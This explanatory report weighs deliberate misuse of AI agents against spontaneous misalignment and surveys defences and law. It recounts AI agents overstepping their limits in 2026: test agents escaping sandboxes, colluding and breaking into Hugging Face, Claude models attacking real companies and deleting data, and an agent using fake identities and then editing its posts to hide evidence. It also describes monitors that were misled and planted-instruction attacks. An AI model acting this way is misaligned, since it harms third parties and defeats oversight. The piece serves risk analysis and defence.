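Misalignment can occur without a malicious person. People who want to cause mass harm are rare, but anybody who gives an agent an ordinary task creates a chance that something will go wrong. Axios expects that billions of agents could soon act for people. If they carried out a billion tasks a day and one in 100 million went seriously wrong, there would be ten serious failures a day.

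AI companies also have the strongest models before anybody else can use them, and some are never released. Companies often test these models with the usual safeguards turned off. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring has to use an open-weight model, which is about six months behind in cybersecurity. If a catastrophe requires a certain level of ability, the companies' own agents will probably reach it first. These agents start with computing power and some access to company systems, which an attacker's agent would have to buy or steal. METR's 2026 assessment found that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not yet have made a rogue deployment highly robust, but METR expected this to change substantially within months.

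Nate Soares takes the argument furthest. He runs the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. In a *New York Times* article that The Star reprinted as *When AI goes rogue*, he calls the July 2026 break-in "GPT's first felony". The agents took internet access because it helped them with a test. Soares expects later ones to take energy, computing power or the help of people who trust them, and eventually to replace humans as the smartest species. "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on," he said.

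The theory behind this view, which Bengio also mentioned, is that an AI system has a reason to seek power and resources because they help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, defend it against two objections:

- Seeking power has costs, and a more direct route to the goal may work better. They reply that a fast enough system could do both, and that a direct route may also build up power along the way.
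- An AI system may act on a bundle of learned habits instead of one consistent goal. They reply that training selects habits because they are useful, and grabbing resources can be a useful habit. They also think that any system with very general abilities would learn to plan.

They conclude only that the theory deserves to be taken seriously, and say that establishing it would take extensive evidence. They are also discussing future systems that surpass people at virtually every mental task. Their argument therefore supports Soares's view of where AI development could end more than it supports a forecast for the next few years.

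Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, sees a more immediate reason for concern in the similar misbehavior of models from several developers, which suggests that one developer's training methods are probably not the cause. He told Scientific American that AI companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent this misbehavior and still can't.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

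In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the collection of 898 software flaws. Each agent had to exploit a flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out how much they could do.

The agents got around both restrictions. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. After reaching the internet, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's internal messaging platform. An unreleased research model did most of this.

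OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face has changed. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on getting the test's solutions from Hugging Face. According to its fuller account in August, most of the agents had already worked out the correct answer by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checks whether the answer was found in the intended way, and they kept attacking Hugging Face because of this check. OpenAI's own version of the test didn't include it, so the attacks gained them nothing.

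Hopeless tasks seem to have been part of the problem. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that spent the most effort tended to take bigger risks.

Some agents read the message board and declined to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

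This was the most serious of the year's unprompted incidents, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". It did not affect OpenAI's customers or products, and Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. A team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

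Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had another such case earlier in the year, when a group of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it.

### Four break-ins by Claude

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Each test gave Claude a fictional scenario and a target machine, and asked it to retrieve a secret from that machine. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. As Anthropic describes them:

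- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
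- An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it recognized that they were real.

Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures, because Claude had kept writing that the internet it could see was a simulation. The company changed its view after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence the model saw. Given clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

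Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness about harm while it tries to finish a task. In a simulated repeat of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

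The damage was real but limited. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe, but we can't infer a failure rate from this, because an agent without internet access could not have done the same thing. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models broke into another company's systems after a testing error gave the model internet access.

### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI, the UK government's testing body, had a similar experience in late July. It asked agents to solve a simulated network and gave them internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

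Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. By contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents.

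In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the prompt doesn't fully explain the result. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because that instruction hadn't seemed necessary before. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

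### Two cases in Australia

In the mildest incident, a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list. Axios called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

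That description lasted until September, when the Australian government revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed "at this stage" to have reached personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth, 2026).

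The political anger was largely about the delay. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too. The case is better evidence of what an agent can gain access to than of why this one did so, which depends on the task it had been given.

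### Does "spontaneous" fit?

In most of these cases, the agent was trying too hard to do something a person had asked for. The word "spontaneous" can mislead here, because it suggests an agent that develops harmful aims of its own.

| Case | Did the task involve hacking? | Sign of a goal beyond the task | Worst known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Some agents worked for the group instead | A company's servers compromised, some private data taken |
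| Four Claude tests | Yes | None found | User data copied and records deleted |
| AISI test | Yes | None reported | No resulting harm found |
| Medicare portal | Unclear | Unclear | Non-public government files opened |
| Fitness class | No | None | A stranger lost a place on a waiting list |

"You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Scientific American. Mitchell thinks that calling this "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name fits because a genie in a story grants the wish by means the wisher would never have accepted.

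These incidents still count as spontaneous misalignment, because nobody asked for the harm. OpenAI asked its agents to hack test software, not to hack Hugging Face. The fitness-class case is a clearer example, because the user's request had nothing to do with hacking. But only the means were spontaneous, since a person set the goal.

This matters for forecasting because an agent that is overzealous about a task has no reason to continue once it has finished, and the harm it does depends partly on the task. An agent with its own harmful aims would not have these limits. None of the 2026 incidents provides clear evidence of such an agent. The closest case is the group of agents at OpenAI, some of which stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the others. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm". Even there, the new goal came from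 the test and the messages of other agents.

An overzealous agent could still cause a catastrophe without malice if its task were long and difficult enough for drastic measures to help. For example, it might switch off a safety system that is in its way.

### Which order do the incidents support?

The incidents strengthen the case for misalignment in one important respect. OpenAI's agents worked for days without human direction on an attack against a company that had real defenders, whereas in the known cases of misuse, people usually chose the targets or approved the main steps. The most independent attack on public record was therefore one that nobody had ordered, and the model behind it had never been available to the public.

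The same evidence also makes deliberate release more plausible. A malicious deployer would want the persistence and willingness to break rules that count as faults in a company's test. The incidents show that an agent can find its own route to a distant target, and doubt that it could was one of the main reasons to question whether deliberate release would work. Open-weight models should give a deployer comparable ability about six months later, and the deployer would then only have to supply a more harmful goal.

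Agents that controlled dozens of servers used them to look for information about a test. An agent with the same access that was told to destroy whatever it could would have done far more harm. Most of the incidents also happened under unusual conditions that companies can change. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and harness of its public products. A malicious deployer has no reason to add such protections.

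Supervised misuse looks like the most likely cause of the first catastrophe, because it requires the least capability from the model and has already done the most harm. The evidence is closer to even on whether an unsupervised release or a misaligned agent is the more likely cause. AI companies will have sufficiently capable agents first, but they are trying to prevent the kind of disaster that someone who deliberately releases an agent wants to cause.

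Public evidence could be misleading about both deliberate misuse and spontaneous misalignment. OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach months late, and careful criminals keep their attacks secret. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the test incidents all involved agents that nobody was monitoring. Unmonitored agents may have done other things that nobody has noticed.

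It remains unsettled whether misuse or misalignment carries more expected harm, because the answer depends heavily on the chance of an extreme outcome. Somebody who thinks, like Soares, that AI development is heading toward human extinction will rank misalignment first even if misuse causes every disaster of the next five years. The 2026 incidents are a reason to take that possibility more seriously, since the models involved misbehaved competently and didn't just talk nonsense, but we can't infer from them whether the chance is one in ten or one in 100,000.

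### A third position

In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead emphasized institutions and society's resilience to harm from AI. From this point of view, it matters less which threat comes first. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off whether the agent in its computers came from a terrorist or a badly run test.

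The weakness of this position is that resilience takes years to build, while the length of the tasks that agents can complete has been doubling every few months. Resilience also works best against harm that society can absorb, such as a two-day blackout. The kind of misaligned superintelligence that Soares worries about would leave nobody to recover. People who find that scenario plausible will still want to prioritize misalignment.

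### Can the two threats be separated?

Work to prevent misalignment can make misuse more dangerous. Researchers often call an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a very powerful misaligned system might take control from humanity, but an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controls it, including people with terrible aims.

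Yum made a similar argument about language agents, which take their goals in ordinary language:

1. Language agents make it easier to align AI with what people intend.
2. They therefore also make it easier to align AI with harmful intentions.
3. This makes harmful systems more likely, probably to the point where language agents do more harm than good.

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who co-wrote the proposal Yum criticized, accepts that there may be such a trade-off but not that it makes alignment a bad idea. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, he objects that Yum counts harms that would occur anyway, such as AI surveillance, and leaves out the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent. The right test is whether a method reduces expected harm from misalignment more than it increases expected harm from misuse.

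Suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that a new method halves the expected harm from misalignment and triples the expected harm from misuse. If misalignment costs $5 billion a year and misuse $200 million, the method saves $2.5 billion and adds $400 million in harm from misuse, so it is well worth having. If misalignment costs only $50 million a year, the method saves $25 million and still adds $400 million. The disagreement between Yum and Kirk-Giannini therefore depends on how dangerous misalignment is. Yum considered it often harmless, but Kirk-Giannini worried about capable systems that act in unintended ways, of which the Hugging Face agents were an early example.

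The risk of misuse also depends on whom a model obeys. A model that follows its developer's rules will refuse a terrorist's request, but one that follows its user will carry it out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment methods plausibly make misuse easier, though some forms of alignment could in principle avoid this. Open-weight models are the difficult case because a deployer can remove their refusals and leave them obedient. OpenAI is now training its models to stay within their assigned task and to stop when the task is impossible. If a criminal used an open-weight model trained this way, it would be less likely to attack the wrong company or attract attention by accident.

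Yum also thought that language agents would encourage malicious groups by letting them read an agent's reasoning. A group that fears unintended errors might go ahead if it could see what the agent was planning. But when Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the attack because it led them to treat everything as a simulation. A deployer reading the same text might have made the same mistake.

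The two threats can also occur together, as Steinhardt warned in 2023. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because of the company's name, and a criminal's agent could make the same mistake with a hospital. If a state launched Dubber and Lazar's military agents, that would be misuse, and if the agents kept spreading afterwards, it would also be a loss of control. In such cases a person is to blame for the release, but the worst of the damage may be unintended.

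A harmful agent might recruit other agents. The agents at OpenAI didn't reliably distrust goals they received from each other, and in AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts an earlier one had left for them on a public website. Both groups were working on tests, but an agent released to do harm could leave similar messages where honest people's agents would read them. Those agents would then do damage their users never asked for, on behalf of a deployer who might no longer be watching.

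## What could prevent or contain such an agent?

An agent released against a power company needs a model, a harness, computing power and a way into the company's network. Different people can try to deny it each of these, and the police can pursue the deployer later. A careful deployer can avoid some of the earliest defenses.

### Access to the strongest models

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they don't rely on refusals alone for their strongest models. Anthropic at first kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing, a program for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations, including some in power and water, from over 15 countries.

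A restricted release stops ordinary criminals from opening an account, but this helps only until a similar model is available elsewhere. On June 2, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they could release them without safeguards. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need such tools for defense, but Glasswing had reached about 200.

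A week later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for signs of misuse. When they detect a request for help with hacking, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fewer than 5% of sessions included a rerouted request. Vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

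After rerouting, an agent may carry on with the weaker model's answers, so the safeguard mainly removes the extra ability that made the new model dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards, and didn't find one, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them.

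These are good results, but most come from Anthropic or from testers it engaged. Only a week before the launch, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. The checks also hinder defenders. Anthropic tells users on a support page to expect frequent rerouting even for routine security work, and it has a verification program that lifts some restrictions for security professionals.

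Account monitoring is well suited to catching an agent that runs for a long time. If a monitor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flagging each request, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 95% chance of flagging an agent that made 3,000 requests. In practice the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misclassifies an attack as authorized testing may keep doing so. Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that are visible only across many requests. But if an agent worked slowly for six months, only the last 30 days of its traffic would still be stored.

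Noticing an attack can also come too late, as it did for some victims of the espionage campaign of September 2025.

Identity checks can keep out people who cannot pass them and give investigators a name to start from. They don't help when an attacker uses somebody else's account, as some ARTEX users did with stolen login keys. They are also hard to introduce quickly. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. The government relaxed the controls about two weeks later, and Fortune (2026) reported that access was back worldwide.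 The episode also shows that a government can have a closed model shut off within days if it thinks the danger is great enough.

### Open-weight models

Nobody can do the same with an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This also weakens the case for layering safeguards on closed models. If refusals, account monitoring and identity checks each independently stopped 80% of would-be attackers, only 0.8% would get past all three. But someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the monitoring and identity checks, and can train away the refusals.

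The developer's best opportunity to prevent such an agent therefore comes before release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

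The score rose by 48 percentage points from one model to the next and would have risen by 57.5 without the filtering, so filtering removed about a sixth of the gain. It probably removed so little because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem solving, which Moonshot did not want to remove. One test doesn't measure how the two versions would differ in a long attack, where a small loss of reliability at each step adds up. But someone with the weights can also train the model further, so filtering at most makes a harmful agent somewhat less capable and more expensive.

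A developer can instead delay publishing a model, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, or not publish it at all. Delay gives defenders time to fix flaws, but one company's decision has little effect if another publishes an equally capable model.

### Attack frameworks

A deployer also needs a harness, and ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw one. Its developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, 2026. An English translation appeared there the same day, and users had copied it more than 6,900 times by November 24, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

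Researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

Many of the 8,427 consoles belonged to security researchers and authorized testers rather than attackers, and the count included a console again each time it moved to a new network address. Half stayed reachable for eight days or less, and about 4,200 were online in the last week. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports that the security company Censys had found 1,465 computers running exposed copies in early November. Censys counted computers at one time, so its figure doesn't contradict the much larger total. Both counts would miss careful attackers, who would not leave their consoles visible.

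It's also unclear what effect the removal had, because ARTEX was getting a lot of publicity that autumn and might have spread even faster if the original had stayed online. But the figures do show that removing one copy of popular software isn't enough to contain it. Cox (2026), in *I’m not going to remove the repository*, spoke to several people who were still distributing ARTEX on GitHub. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, adds that there is now a commercial version. GitHub could remove the copies it finds, but legitimate testers use the same software, and people can share it elsewhere.

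### Computing power and agent identification

Computing power is harder to copy than code, and most people who need a good GPU rent it from a cloud provider. The provider can check who the customer is, cut off a machine after a complaint and keep records for the police.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The identity checks would make it harder to rent a machine under a false name. The reporting requirement would miss a released agent, because running an existing model takes far less computing than training a large one. The rule also would not cover American customers or providers outside American control. Customer checks would not stop an agent that breaks into somebody else's GPU server and copies itself there.

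Another idea is to make agents identify themselves. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three measures: identifiers that show people which agent they are dealing with, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An investigator could use an identifier to trace a misbehaving agent to its user, which would help with hijacked agents and accidents like the ones of summer 2026.

Somebody who releases an agent to do harm would not register it, and could try to pass it off as a person or a legitimate service. The FBI warned in December that attackers may already falsify the labels software uses to identify itself to websites. Digital signatures would make an identifier harder to forge, but they wouldn't reveal an agent that has no identifier. A water company could still block any agent that doesn't identify itself from connecting to its systems. That would be useful where few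 outsiders have a reason to connect, but much less useful on a public website.

### Keeping an agent out

Targets control the remaining defenses, which don't depend on the agent's origin or model. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirms that frameworks such as ARTEX use familiar techniques, so familiar defenses should still work if organizations apply them quickly and consistently.

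The simplest measure is to connect fewer systems to the internet, because an agent can't attack a controller it can't reach. This and stronger passwords would probably have stopped many of the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. An agent may still reach a controller through the office network, so CISA also recommends dividing networks into separate parts. The water utility that Claude explored in January 2026 kept the attackers out of its control systems even after they broke into its office network.

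Switzerland's national cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, wants organizations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. This is difficult for many utilities because operators of industrial equipment often have to test an update and wait for a planned shutdown before installing it. They can meet the deadline more easily for the office systems and remote-access services that an intruder is likely to reach first. Even prompt updates don't fix flaws that the software maker hasn't discovered or stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

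The Swiss agency recommends a second proof of identity for every login from the internet, to protect against stolen passwords. The FBI recommends replacing permanent passwords for software with temporary ones that allow only a specific task. It also advises against fixing flaws simply in order of severity. An agent can quickly combine several minor mistakes to gain full control, so the urgent flaws are those on a path to an important system.

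A released agent could also attack an organization through the organization's own AI tools, by planting instructions in outside material that they read, such as emails or invoices. The FBI says that any tool that reads such material should be unable to make payments or change settings without a person's approval. This would limit what the agent could do with planted instructions.

### Stopping an agent that gets in

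*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers who use these frameworks give up stealth for speed. Some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours, so a company with no security staff on duty overnight might not discover one until the next morning.

The FBI therefore recommends automatic containment, in which software cancels a stolen password or disconnects an infected machine at once, and staff review the decision afterwards. A false alarm in an office may leave an employee unable to read email for an hour, but disconnecting the wrong computer in a water plant could interrupt the supply. A utility has to decide in advance which machines software may disconnect on its own. CISA asks organizations to name people who can carry out containment measures that managers have approved and staff have tested beforehand.

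Lists of known attackers' network addresses are less useful than they used to be. The Hacker News describes agents that replaced a blocked address within minutes, and the FBI says the addresses it publishes are a historical record. Unusual behavior, such as a sudden burst of requests or a computer contacting services for the first time, is a better sign of an attack. A slow agent would not produce a burst, but it would still have to do something unusual to get from an email server to a pump.

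As a last resort, staff can disconnect the controls and run the equipment by hand, though few organizations say they can do this for more than two days. This works even if nobody understands the attack yet. It limits the harm but doesn't remove the agent, which may still be on the network when staff reconnect the controls.

### Help for utilities

Small utilities are the most likely victims and the least able to follow all this advice. On December 1, 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, a six-step approach to protecting critical infrastructure and keeping essential services running. Patel said it aims to help organizations "stay prepared, respond faster, and streamline reporting" (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Countershift isn't specific to utilities, and guidance is of limited use to a town whose water system has no security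 staff.

Money for this purpose is scarce. The 2021 US infrastructure law set aside $250 million over five years, ending in fiscal 2026, for cybersecurity at rural, municipal and other small electric utilities. Split equally among the country's roughly 3,000 electric utilities, that would be about $83,000 each over the five years, less than a security specialist earns in one.

Cybersecurity rules are also uneven. Operators of the American high-voltage grid must meet cybersecurity standards, but these mostly don't cover local distribution networks. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check water systems' cybersecurity, then withdrew the instruction after several states sued. Glasswing's power and water partners may help small utilities indirectly, because some of the new partners maintain software that many other organizations use. Fixes to that software also protect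 the small utilities that install them.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more from AI?

Defenders have some advantages. They can often use the best models first and without restrictions, they have access to their own code, and one repair can protect every user of a program. Anthropic hopes that AI will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage, because developers will use it to find flaws before they release software.

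There is some evidence that AI can help defenders find software flaws that a rogue agent could exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic also used its model Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Experts checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious in those projects, and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious.

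Repairs were much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the open-source software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). The count is low partly because most reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But a repair took two weeks on average, and some of the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked the company to slow down. Anthropic accepts that the period when people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly is dangerous.

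The benefit of a software fix depends on how quickly users install it. Suppose an attacker needs one day to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack. An organization that installs updates after 30 days is vulnerable for 29 days, and one that installs them after two days is vulnerable for one. If AI cuts the attacker's preparation to an hour, the slower organization's exposure barely changes, but the faster one's almost doubles.

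For slow organizations, the bigger change is in scale. They were always vulnerable for most of the month, but human attackers didn't have time to try them all. Agents can try far more of them, which is the change CISA emphasizes. AI may therefore help defenders at a large software company but make things worse for a small water utility, at least until someone provides small utilities with defenses that need little attention.

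Uneven security across utilities helps someone who releases an agent without caring which utility fails. Average security could improve a great deal and still leave the agent several badly protected utilities to attack.

### What the law can do

Criminal law applies most directly to the deployer. The closest US precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a worm that spread much further than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to get into computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. Congress has since rewritten parts of the statute, but the case suggests that "the program chose the victims" would be a weak defense.

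It is harder to say what should happen to someone who never asked their agent to break into anything. A person who tells an agent to make as much money as possible, and leaves it unsupervised while it steals from a bank's customers, may have been careless without intending a crime. This argument is easier to make when the goal is more open-ended.

Prosecution is also unlikely to deter a state, an apocalyptic group or somebody who expects to stay anonymous. Arresting the deployer doesn't stop an agent that no longer depends on them.

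Other laws place duties on companies that develop the most advanced models. The dates and requirements for the three American states come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties of large developers | Likely effect on a deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Outsiders can see what safeguards a company promises |
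| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Officials hear of a serious incident sooner |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Somebody outside the company checks its safety practices |
| EU AI Act, in stages since 2024 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks from the most capable models | A company may have to hold back a model |

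California's law comes close to describing a released agent. The catastrophic risks it covers include a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law requires large developers to explain how they handle such risks but doesn't forbid them to release a model. Its reporting deadlines are also far too long for a report to help contain an attack that takes three hours, though the report could help the next target.

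Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act contains relatively little about malicious misuse. A voluntary code of practice fills much of the gap. Companies that follow it must assess every model in the most capable class for four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They must test the model as part of an agent with tools and, if the risk is unacceptable, restrict or withhold its release. A company that doesn't sign the code must meet the act's requirements in some other way. The EU has postponed separate duties for AI systems in high-risk uses until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

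All these duties work best on a company that sells access to its own model. The EU's rules also apply to open-weight models in the most capable class, but once the weights are public, no regulator can recall them. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and American states would probably struggle to enforce their laws against a company that does no business in them.

It is unclear who would pay for the damage. The deployer may be unknown, or too poor to compensate a city for a blackout. A victim could sue the model's developer for negligence, but the developer would answer that a criminal misused the model or removed its safeguards. ARTEX's original developer could say that it was meant for authorized testing and that they withdrew it. People who kept distributing it after the FBI's warning would find that argument harder to make, although they could also point to legitimate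 users. Customers might also bring claims against the utility if it had left a controller open to the internet with a default password.
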